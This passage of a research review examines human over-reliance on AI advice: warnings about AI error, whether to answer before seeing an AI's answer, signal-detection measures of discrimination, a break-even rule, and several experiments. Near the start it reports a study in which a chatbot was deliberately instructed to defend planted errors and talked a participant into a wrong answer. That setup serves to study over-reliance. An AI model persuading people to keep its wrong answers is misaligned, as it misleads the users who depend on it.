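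Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked more directly at how people handle a chatbot's answers. They recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They had planted errors in the chatbot's answers and instructed it to defend those errors if challenged. They then looked for which behaviours were associated with high or low over-reliance.

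People who over-relied on the chatbot often pasted whole paragraphs without editing them, or went back to its answer for each item they ranked. Those who relied on it less tended to read the task closely first and edit what they pasted. These are only correlations, and the one for pasting partly reflects how over-reliance was measured. For the summary and the trip, over-reliance was the share of planted errors that remained in the final text, so people who pasted more of the chatbot's text would usually have kept more of its errors.

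Some people over-rely on AI even when they question its answers. In the ranking task, nine people paused, doubted the chatbot's answer and asked about it, but still relied on it heavily. One said he had explained why he disagreed and the chatbot had convinced him. These people checked the answer with the same chatbot that had made the mistake.

### Warning people about AI errors

If people accept wrong answers because they forget that an AI can err, a reminder should help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this with an easy task. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in each of 60 pictures. An AI's recommendation appeared above each picture and was wrong for 10 of them, all the same type of sample, with a 60/40 split between the colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without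 the AI.

In the first experiment, one group was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and another was told that 80% were correct. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives error rates on the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and group | With the AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
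| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The last row makes this unusually good evidence that people follow an AI when they shouldn't. In the first phase, people without the AI classified about 97% of all the pictures correctly, while the AI was right for 83%. If their errors were independent, the AI would have been right in only about one disagreement in seven. In the first experiment, participants who had been told nothing about the AI's accuracy guessed that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but they still followed many of its mistakes. A false belief about the AI's accuracy therefore can't easily explain these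 errors, though it could explain those in the students' pass-or-fail predictions in Rastogi and colleagues' experiments.

The warnings had mixed results. In the first experiment, people who read "20% wrong" made reliably fewer errors than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI phase, and the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could be due to chance. The general warning, worded the same way in both later experiments, nearly halved errors in the second but barely changed them in the third while the AI was on. People who are warned that an AI sometimes errs still don't know which answers to check. In this task they could find the errors by looking at the picture, but checking an AI's answer is much harder with a mammogram or an unfamiliar question.

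Warnings may also work better against commission errors than omission errors. In a flight-simulation study from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Working in pairs reduced neither. A warned person can check a recommendation, but gets no signal to check anything when the system misses a problem.

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, unwarned participants kept making the AI's characteristic mistake after the AI was removed. They made it in 24% of the relevant pictures, compared with 6% for people who had never used the AI (last column of the table). Participants who had read the warning made it in 15%, which did not differ reliably from 6%. The warning may have made people less likely to repeat the AI's errors on their own, even when it did little to stop them from following its wrong recommendations.

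## The argument for estimating before consulting the AI

Apart from warnings, a common remedy for over-reliance is to change the order, so that people answer the question themselves before they see the AI's answer. Rader and colleagues recommend this order for advice from other people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, a summary of their experiments. The argument for it has four premises:

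1. Seeing the AI's answer first reduces a person's own thinking or steers it.
2. Recording a first estimate prevents this.
3. As a result, people accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers, and this fall is larger than any fall in the right answers they accept.
4. The gain from rejecting wrong answers exceeds the cost of rejecting right ones and of the extra work.

The recommendation needs all four. People who answer first may think harder, for example, and still reject right and wrong answers equally often.

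### Critiquing systems and second readers

The estimate-first order is much older than chatbots. In the early 1980s, Perry Miller built ATTENDING, a program for anaesthetists. The doctor entered the patient's problems and a proposed plan, and the program commented on the plan's risks and on the alternatives. Researchers called such programs critiquing systems. In 1983, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN, a program for planning cancer treatment, to work similarly. Doctors had found it annoying to override the program's recommendations, so the new version let them enter their own plan first and commented only on important differences. Preventing anchoring was not the reason for the change to ONCOCIN.

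In 1998, US regulators approved the first commercial software for marking suspicious spots on mammograms, but only as a "second reader". Radiologists had to read the images first, then turn on the marks and look again at the marked spots. They were also not supposed to dismiss something suspicious just because the software hadn't marked it. The software could therefore add findings but not remove them, which guards against the omission errors that Chen and colleagues saw in Nottingham.

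In a 2001 study of 12,860 screening mammograms, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey found 41 cancers before turning on the software's marks and 49 afterwards. The share of women they recalled for more tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Some of the extra cancers may have come from looking twice. Because nobody saw the marks first, the study can't show whether the order mattered.

### Experiments with human advisors

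Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, directly compared estimating before and after seeing advice, using advice from people. They asked 88 students to date 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. Everyone saw the guesses of the same earlier participant, who had been about as accurate as a typical student. Half of the students recorded their own estimate before seeing each guess. The other half saw the guess first and then wrote down what they would have said without it. Both groups then gave a final estimate and could use the guess if they wished.

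| | Own estimate first | Advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance of "own" estimate from the advice | 55 years | 20 years |
| Median distance of final estimate from the advice | 21 years | 12 years |
| Average weight on advice, from "own" to final estimate | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Average stated chance that the advice was close to the truth | 48.8% | 54.4% |

Students who saw the advice first could not set it aside, even when told to. They also trusted it more than the other group did, although by then both groups had the same information. Koehler and Beauregard call this an illusion of confirmation. The students trusted the advice more because it was close to what they took to be their own opinion, but the advice itself had produced that closeness. The difference in trust disappeared once the researchers accounted for how close each student's estimate was to the advice. Both groups trusted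 the advice far too much, as it was close to the truth (by the same definition) for only 15 of the 100 events.

The weights in the table also show that asking for an independent estimate after someone has seen the advice can be misleading. Suppose a woman would have said 1800 unaided and sees advice of 1900. The advice pulls her "own" estimate to 1860, and she then moves 30% of the remaining distance, to 1872. Her measured weight on advice is 0.3, but the advice has moved her 72% of the way from 1800 to 1900.

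This is good evidence that advice can steer people's thinking. Advice cannot affect an estimate recorded beforehand, but it still influences the final answer, as Schultze and colleagues' experiments with useless advice showed. It is also unclear whether students who answered first did better, because Koehler and Beauregard compared their estimates with the advice rather than with the truth. The advisor was about as accurate as the students, so the best average weight on the advice was about 0.5, but those who answered first gave it only 0.38. Koehler and Beauregard suggest that seeing the advice first might make people more accurate by offsetting this egocentric discounting.

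People can also follow advice less closely when they see it before making their own estimate. In one of Rader and colleagues' experiments, 605 people guessed the ages of people in photographs and could win a small bonus for accuracy. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, so it was usually sensible. People who saw it first were less confident in it than people who had already guessed, and their final answers were further from it. In another experiment, people who saw the advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to search for further clues. This counts against the idea that seeing an answer first stops people from thinking, though people who guessed first had looked for clues before the advice appeared.

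The two sets of experiments may differ because a face gives people something to check the advice against. Someone who sees "41" next to a photograph can look for wrinkles, but a student who sees "1368" for the start of the Ming dynasty may know nothing to check it against. If so, seeing an AI's answer first will probably influence people most on questions they know little about.

Rader and colleagues also tested bad advice in an experiment with 1,232 people. Some participants read, for example, that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. Those who saw such advice before guessing stayed closer to it, and were less accurate, than those who guessed first. Guessing first therefore moved people closer to sensible advice and further from bad advice, which is more than the third premise requires.

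People who guessed first could compare the advice with their own answer, and they tended to trust advice that was close to it and ignore advice that was far away. This works if advice that seems far off is usually wrong, as it was here by design, but it works badly with a very accurate AI. If the AI's typical error is half the person's and their errors are independent, the person's error accounts for 80% of the gap between their answers on average, so a large gap is mainly a reason for people to doubt their own answer.

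Accounts differ on whether guessing first improves accuracy overall. The Association for Psychological Science says people who guessed first were more accurate. Joaquin (2023), in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, says accuracy was similar across a wide range of advice, and that people who saw the advice first did worse only when it was extreme. In both accounts, people did better with advice, in either order, than without it.

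Joaquin also describes the oldest of these experiments, by Sniezek and Buckley. Participants answered two-option questions about business news, such as whether Americans spent 41% of their food money in supermarkets or in restaurants, and received advice from other participants. When the advisors agreed with each other, people who had answered first gave the advisors' answer 86.5% of the time, not reliably different from the 88% among people who saw the advice first. Yet people who had answered first were more accurate. If both groups received equally good advice and followed it about equally often, the people who had answered first must have been better at choosing which advice to follow.

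Of the results from studies with human advisors, this one supports the third premise most directly, although the ranking of the groups does not show how large the benefit was. The advisors also knew no more than the people they advised, so people lost little by rejecting their advice.

### The case for holding off

Forming an opinion first might also make people use advice less well, because they become attached to it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested this by preventing some participants from forming an opinion. In their first study, 34 students estimated the calories in a named food, saw five other people's estimates and answered again. Another 33 saw six people's estimates but only a code letter in place of the food's name, so they had to rely entirely on the advice.

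| Study | Average error of people who knew the food | Average error of people who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1: those who knew the food recorded an estimate before the advice | 76.2 | 66.0 |
| 2: nobody recorded an estimate before the advice | 76.0 | 66.1 |
| 3: as study 2, but the second group learned the food's name and could revise | 78.2 | 63.9 before learning it, 66.2 after |

People made better estimates when they did not know what food they were estimating. In the first study, those who knew kept their first answer 52.5% of the time. Although they had six opinions, including their own, their estimates were about as accurate as the average of two opinions. Those who did not know the food used all six opinions more evenly and were more accurate, though they felt less confident.

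Recording an answer does not seem to have caused the problem. People who knew the food had almost the same average error whether they had recorded an estimate (76.2) or not (76.0). Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel infer that people form an opinion as soon as they know the question, even when nobody asks for it. People in the second study saw the advice together with the question, so the comparison is also a rough test of order. It suggests that writing down an estimate first neither helped nor harmed accuracy, but it compares separate studies rather than randomly assigned groups. They also cite a 2003 study by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt that points to harm from commitment, in which people who had first chosen one of three options made worse use of what other group members told them.

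In the third study, people made one estimate from the advice alone, then learned the food's name and revised about 80% of their answers. They were still more accurate than people who had known the name from the start. An opinion formed after using the advice therefore reduced accuracy less than one formed before or alongside it.

These results depended on the quality of the advice. People who don't know the question can only combine the advice they get. The average of five or six estimates had an error of about 55 to 58, compared with 91 for one person working alone. With a single advisor of ordinary accuracy, they could only have copied the advice and would have done worse than people who knew the food. A very accurate AI is more like the average of six estimates than like one ordinary advisor. Joaquin's own experiment, on investment decisions, fits this, because accurate algorithmic advice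 improved people's judgments only when they saw it first.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept advice

To learn whether answering first helps people reject wrong advice in particular, researchers need to measure discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, separately from a general readiness to accept advice. They can do this with signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar.

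Imagine that each piece of advice seems more or less plausible to a person. Right advice seems more plausible on average, but some wrong advice seems plausible too. The person accepts everything above a certain threshold. Lowering the threshold makes them readier to accept advice, so they accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Better discrimination means that right and wrong advice differ more in how plausible they seem. If plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of advice, the usual measure of discrimination is

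$$d' = z(\text{share of right advice accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong advice accepted})$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50% and about 0.84 for 80%.

Suppose Nadia accepts 80% of an AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of 0.84. She then starts answering first, and one of two things might happen:

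| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 50% | 0.84 |
| She becomes warier | 70% | 37.5% | 0.84 |
| She judges advice better | 75% | 30% | 1.20 |

In the second row, her acceptance of wrong answers falls by 12.5 points and her acceptance of right ones by 10, although she is no better at telling them apart. The third premise can therefore be true of someone who has only become more suspicious.

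One experiment shows how easily a change in readiness can look like better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 online listings, using photographs, technical details and a verdict from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them, as judged by three car experts. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, an explanation, or both.

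| What people saw besides the overall verdict | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong | *d′* | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.30 | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 0.23 | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 0.32 | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts with explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | 66.9% |

The *d′* values, calculated from the published rates, are low and differ little. People with the richest display made more correct decisions mainly because they followed the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. Mishra and colleagues likewise found no reliable evidence that any display helped people tell right advice from wrong. Every group scored below the 75% they would have achieved by always following the AI.

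The separate verdicts made people more willing to follow the AI only when the two agreed. On those listings, the share of wrong overall verdicts that people rejected fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. The agreement didn't justify more trust, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not its separate verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake.

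Because nobody recorded a first estimate, this experiment tests the effect of how an AI presents its advice, not whether people should answer first. But the same problem affects experiments that vary whether people answer before or after seeing the advice. If people who answer first accept fewer wrong answers from the AI, they may have become better at judging advice or just warier of all of it. Researchers can tell which only if they also measure how often people accept right answers.

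### The break-even rule

Whether answering first is worth it depends on how often the AI is right when the person would disagree with it. Call that share *r*, and suppose that each question has two possible answers, so that when the two disagree, one of them must be right. If the person accepts a share *a* of the AI's right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones, their accuracy in these cases is

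$$ra + (1-r)(1-b)$$

The first term counts the right answers they accept and the second counts the wrong answers they reject. If answering first lowers *a* by Δ*a* and *b* by Δ*b*, their accuracy changes by

$$(1-r)\,\Delta b - r\,\Delta a$$

When both kinds of acceptance fall, the change is positive only if

$$\frac{\Delta b}{\Delta a} > \frac{r}{1-r}$$

Suppose the AI is right in 60% of disagreements. Answering first then improves accuracy only if it reduces acceptance of wrong answers by more than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as much as it reduces acceptance of right ones. If both fall by 10 points, the person gains 0.4 × 10 = 4 points of accuracy from rejecting wrong answers and loses 0.6 × 10 = 6 points from rejecting right ones, a net loss of 2 points in these cases.

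If Nadia only becomes warier, her ratio is 12.5/10 = 1.25 and she loses 1 point. In that case, the third premise would be true and the fourth false. If she judges advice better, her ratio is 20/5 = 4 and she gains 5 points.

The threshold rises steeply as the AI improves. For a person who is right 60% of the time alone and whose errors are independent of the AI's, it is:

| AI's accuracy | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | Fall in wrong acceptances needed per point of fall in right ones |
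|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1 |
| 70% | 61% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 73% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 86% | 6 |
| 99% | 98.5% | 66 |

If an AI is right 99% of the time and answering first makes a person accept its right answers 2 percentage points less often, the person would have to accept its wrong answers 132 percentage points less often to break even, which is impossible. If the AI is no more accurate than the person, answering first helps whenever it reduces acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. An experiment that finds a benefit with a mediocre AI is therefore weak evidence about whether answering first would help with a very good one.

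The used-car experiment illustrates the rule, though its figures cover all decisions rather than just disagreements. People who saw only the overall verdict accepted the AI's wrong answers 8.4 percentage points less often than people who saw the richest display, and its right answers 9.6 points less often. The ratio of the first reduction to the second is about 0.9, but when an AI is right 75% of the time, the ratio must exceed 3 for accuracy to improve. The verdict-only group was therefore 5.1 points less accurate.

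The rule treats the two kinds of mistake as equally harmful. If following a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold is a third as high, so at *r* = 0.6 it falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The threshold is higher for questions with more than two possible answers, because a person who rejects a wrong answer may have a different wrong answer. If answering first makes people accept more of the right answers, it helps as long as they don't also accept many more of the wrong ones. Answering first seemed to increase acceptance of the sensible advice in Rader and colleagues' experiments.

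Another drawback of answering first is the extra work. If the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 70%, with independent errors, they disagree on 46% of two-option questions. Nadia's gain of 5 points on those questions would raise her overall accuracy by 2.3 points. To get it, she would have to work out her own answer to every question, including the 54% on which she and the AI agree.

Thinking first may also affect the advice people receive. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue that people who have thought a decision through are more likely to mention their own view when they ask for advice. The advisor may then anchor on that view, in which case their answer is no longer an independent check on it.

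## Experiments on the order of estimate and advice with lay participants

In experiments with an AI advisor, the researcher decides when the AI is wrong and can compare how people handle its mistakes when they answer before seeing its advice and when they answer after. These experiments can therefore test the case for answering first more directly than most experiments with human advisors. Most of the AI experiments recruit members of the public online. Their results conflict, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) still describes the effect of order on decisions as unclear.

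### Early evidence for answering first

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked people to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Some participants saw an algorithm's estimate before giving their own, and some never saw one. Others gave an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then gave a second estimate. This last group's second estimates were the most accurate.

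The participants who estimated first also answered twice, so part of their advantage may have come from thinking again. Their greater overall accuracy also doesn't show that they rejected more of the algorithm's mistakes, because they might have made better use of its good estimates instead. In Rader and colleagues' experiments, people who guessed first made better use of sensible human advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, separately analysed the cases where the AI was wrong. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. In each meal, they had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and swap it for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested and explained swaps, but picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals.

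Each participant worked under two conditions, chosen at random. In some conditions, participants had no AI or saw its advice immediately. The other conditions used cognitive forcing functions, Buçinca and colleagues' term for designs meant to make people think before they accept advice. In these three designs, people answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

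| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole swap right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole swap right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance on the AI when people chose which ingredient to remove, but accuracy across all meals stayed about the same. The averages in the table imply that, when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, which nearly cancels out. The same calculation for the whole swap gives slightly lower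 accuracy with the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, people did much worse with any form of advice than with none.

These figures pool three designs, only one of which had people answer first, so they are weaker evidence for answering first than they seem. Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable differences among the three. But the full experiment had nine conditions, so each design would have had only about 45 participants, too few to tell whether answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

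### Who disliked the forcing designs, and who gained

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people liked the most effective designs least, though the average ratings show only a mild dislike. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, people rated the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and immediate advice 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

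The main evidence for the trade-off is a correlation in which people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. The designs may have caused both, or people may have trusted the AI less because they had caught its mistakes.

The researchers also split participants into two halves by their need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy hard thinking. They concluded that the forcing designs helped the high half more, and warned that such designs could widen existing gaps in performance. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of whole swaps that the high half got right from 2% to 11%. The low half's rise, from 3% to 6%, could be due to chance, but a reliable gain in only one half does not establish that the halves differ. On the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, the two halves gained almost equally (from 8% to 29% and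 from 9% to 26%).

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several forcing designs in AI-assisted writing. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking were less accurate at judging whether the AI's plans and drafts contained errors, so careful thinkers may not always catch more errors.

### Protecting a judgment and protecting a decision

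If a person records an answer before seeing the AI's, the AI cannot have influenced that answer, but wrong advice can still lead the person to abandon a right answer in the final decision. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy both before and after the advice, and their results are easy to misread if one confuses the two measurements.

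Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see its rating and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. But in a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people who had made their own predictions about reoffending rarely changed them after seeing a program's predictions. Agudo and colleagues suspected that part of the reason for this difference was whether people saw the system's assessment before or after making their own.

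In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements that pointed to the same verdict. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, matching the statements in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third.

In each case, all participants judged the probability of guilt (high, medium or low) with the AI's rating off the screen, and also looked at the AI's rating and either confirmed or changed it. The order of these two steps varied between participants. The table shows how many participants were right in the case where the AI was wrong.

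| | Estimate-first group (74 people) | AI-first group (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, AI's rating off the screen | 66.2%, before seeing the rating | 36.8%, after seeing the rating |
| Judgment with the AI's rating on the screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The gap between 66.2% and 36.8% shows that wrong advice can spoil a judgment, which is the argument's first premise, but not that answering first leads to better decisions. The people in the estimate-first group had not yet seen the AI's mistake when they gave those answers, so the comparison is between people who had received wrong advice and people who had received none.

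After the estimate-first group saw the AI's rating, the number of people who were right fell from 49 to 32. Their accuracy of 43.2% was not significantly higher than the AI-first group's 34.2% at the same step. On each group's last answer, accuracy was 43.2% for the estimate-first group and 36.8% for the AI-first group, so the estimate-first group's lead had shrunk from 29 points to 6.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between 43.2% and 34.2% runs from about 7 points worse to 25 points better for the estimate-first group.

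The AI's mistake mostly made people unsure. Only 10 people in the estimate-first group and 15 in the AI-first group adopted its wrong rating. There were only three possible answers, so the others who were wrong at that step, 32 in the estimate-first group and 35 in the AI-first group, must have chosen "medium".

That may have been reasonable, because participants did not know how accurate the AI was, and someone who thinks an AI is about as reliable as they are should be close to undecided when it contradicts them. The interface may also have contributed, because participants had to confirm or change the AI's rating rather than their own earlier answer. They might have kept more of their correct answers if the screen had started from their own answer.

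The first comparison is misleading because it compares people who had seen the AI's rating with people who hadn't. The same comparison favors the AI-first group in the two cases where the AI was right. With the AI's rating off the screen, 63.2% of the AI-first group judged both of these cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of the estimate-first group. If the gap of 29 points after wrong advice were counted as a benefit of answering first, this gap of 28 points would have to be counted as a disadvantage.

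The second experiment was larger and preregistered, with 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries. Each judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them. The statements pointed even more clearly to one verdict. Participants gave their own judgments of the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 (low) to 100 (high).

| Cases in which the AI was wrong | Estimate-first group | AI-first group |
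|---|---|---|
| Own judgment of guilt when the statements indicated innocence | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Own judgment of guilt when the statements indicated guilt | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Right in all three cases with the AI's rating on the screen | 31.3% | 29.5% |
| Followed the AI's wrong rating at least once | 21.1% | 24.2% |

The AI's wrong ratings again distorted the judgments of people who had already seen them, by 9 or 10 points. But with the rating on the screen, the two groups were almost equally accurate and followed the AI's mistakes about equally often, and neither difference was statistically significant. When the AI was right, the groups' own judgments did not differ reliably, so the AI-first group's advantage in the first experiment did not recur.

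In both experiments, answering first protected people's judgments without reliably protecting their decisions. The experiments with useless advice pointed the same way.

A judgment made before seeing the AI's advice is still valuable if someone uses it before the advice changes it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should judge a case first, the AI should give a second opinion, and an auditor or committee should examine any disagreement. The auditor then learns what the person thought independently, which is information an organisation loses if it keeps only the final answer.

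### Two experiments that favoured seeing the AI first

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of estimate and advice in an online study that 298 people completed. Participants imagined working in a university support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. They saw the students' grades, exam results, family background and debts. The researchers had fixed the AI's predictions in advance, and four of the 15 were wrong. About half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the others made their own prediction first and could change it after seeing the AI's. About half of each group also saw which three facts supported the AI's prediction.

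People who answered first accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions. The estimated effect was 0.46 in log odds (p = 0.001), which multiplies the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6. Someone who accepted half of the AI's wrong predictions when shown them immediately would accept about 61% after answering first. The abstract contains the more cautious claim that there is no evidence that answering first reduces over-reliance.

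The participants who answered first also agreed with the AI slightly more often overall, but that difference was smaller and could be due to chance. The increase therefore seems concentrated on wrong predictions, where the recommendation to answer first requires a decrease.

Spillner and colleagues had expected answering first to reduce over-reliance, partly because of the meal experiment. They suggest that people who had already put time into a prediction became more open to the AI's suggestion. The AI may instead have confirmed people's own mistakes. When there are only two possible answers, a person and an AI who are both wrong always agree. A person who answers first and then sees the AI agree may feel no need to look again, while someone who sees the AI's answer first might still check it against the student's record. With about ten ingredients to choose from, as in the meal experiment,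 a person and the AI would make the same mistake less often.

The result needs to be replicated because all participants saw the same four mistakes, so it could depend on the particular students in those cases. Participants received a flat payment with no bonus for accuracy, which gave them little reason to think hard in either order. People who answered first were right about 67% of the time before seeing the AI's advice. Final accuracy across both orders was 73%, the same as the AI's alone.

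In the same study, people's stated trust in the AI correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often they agreed with it, which is a reason not to judge these designs by questionnaire. Explanations were associated with higher stated trust among people who answered first and lower trust among those who saw the AI's prediction immediately, but they had no reliable effect on over-reliance in either group.

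Joaquin's investment experiment shows what answering first can cost when the AI is very good. Its 183 participants estimated the chance that start-up companies would succeed from four ratings between 1 and 5: leadership (*L*), proprietary technology (*P*), market conditions (*M*) and the strength of competitors (*C*). The true chance came from a formula:

$$\text{log odds of success} = -2.4 + 0.4L + 0.6P + 0.2M - 0.4C$$

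A company rated 4 for leadership, 5 for technology, 3 for its market and 2 for its competitors has log odds of 2, which is an 88% chance of success. After practising on 18 companies, people working alone still underestimated strong companies' chances and overestimated weak ones', a pattern known as conservatism.

| Group | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No advice | 20.7 |
| Own estimate first, then the AI's advice | 18.6 |
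| AI's advice first | 12.7 |

People who saw the advice first were reliably more accurate than both other groups. Those who answered first were not reliably more accurate than people with no advice at all, even though the AI had shown them the right answer each time. They saw the advice alongside a reminder of their own estimate, which may have strengthened their attachment to that estimate.

The AI in this experiment was never wrong, so the best weight on its advice was always 1. This means the experiment can measure the harm from under-reliance but not from over-reliance. Participants had read only that the AI was 80% accurate, so some caution was sensible.

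### Changing what happens after the first answer

If people abandon correct answers when they see the AI's advice, a better design might help them compare the two answers at that point. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested one such design with 628 people, who chose exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training, but the AI recommends Pilates.

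An ordinary explanation for recommending Pilates lists its advantages, while a contrastive one gives the reasons it suits a particular person better than resistance training. Some participants chose an exercise first and then saw the AI's choice compared with theirs. Others, before deciding, saw the AI's choice compared with the answer that a model predicted most people would give.

The two groups did not differ reliably in the accuracy of their decisions or in how much they learned about the task, but people who saw the comparison before deciding felt more competent, more in control and more connected to the AI. Buçinca and colleagues had suspected that an AI that comments on each decision afterwards would seem like a micromanager. The experiment is not a pure test of order, because one group saw a comparison with their own answer and the other saw a comparison with a predicted one. Even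 so, tailoring the explanation to a person's actual answer did not reliably improve accuracy or learning over using a predicted answer.

Another approach is to let people discuss disagreements with the AI. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system for predicting whether applicants would be admitted to a graduate programme. Participants first rated how much each aspect of an application, such as research ability, helped or hurt the applicant's chances. They then discussed the points of disagreement with the AI. They could revise their ratings, and the AI could update its assessment. These participants relied on the AI more appropriately and performed better than those who used a conventional AI with explanations.

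Ma and colleagues deliberately included cases that were hard for both people and the AI, with accuracy of around 50–55%, and they say that discussion may not be worthwhile when either is very good at the task. Because the system changed several things at once, its success can't be attributed to people stating their views first. They also warn that forcing people to think before seeing advice can cause under-reliance.

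Breaking a task into smaller decisions has had more mixed results. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people checked factual claims with an AI's help, and some judged its intermediate steps before reaching a verdict. This could work better than a single decision when the AI's advice was misleading, but no workflow suited every case. Judging the steps also depended on people relying appropriately on the AI at each one, so part of the reliance problem moved to the intermediate steps.

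### Adapting to the case and to repeated use

Buçinca and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a system should use forcing designs, such as asking for a first answer, only where they are likely to improve the decision, given the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. The break-even rule implies that answering first is more likely to be worthwhile on cases the AI often gets wrong than on routine ones.

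*Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimated how likely the person and the AI each were to be right in each case. It tested three ways of using these estimates: showing them to the person, adapting the AI's recommendation, and adapting the order of work. Overall, these methods reduced people's trust in wrong advice without making them distrust right advice, and they improved performance. The approach depends on knowing in advance which cases a person will find difficult, which is much easier in a repeated, standard task than in an open-ended conversation with a chatbot.

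People may also change how they use a design as they get used to it. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which people make a series of forecasts in a task inspired by aviation. The experiment varies the order of estimate and advice, and whether people receive a warning about the AI's accuracy. It includes every combination, so it could show whether a warning changes the effect of the order. Suffel has published the experimental design but no results.

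Most research ignores such changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes over repeated use. They divide the effect of having help all along into two parts:

$$\text{overall effect} = \text{immediate effect} + \text{habituation effect}$$

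The immediate effect is the change when someone first receives help. The habituation effect is the further change in someone who has had help on every earlier case. Either effect can be positive or negative, because people might learn which advice to trust, come to accept all of it, or start ignoring it.

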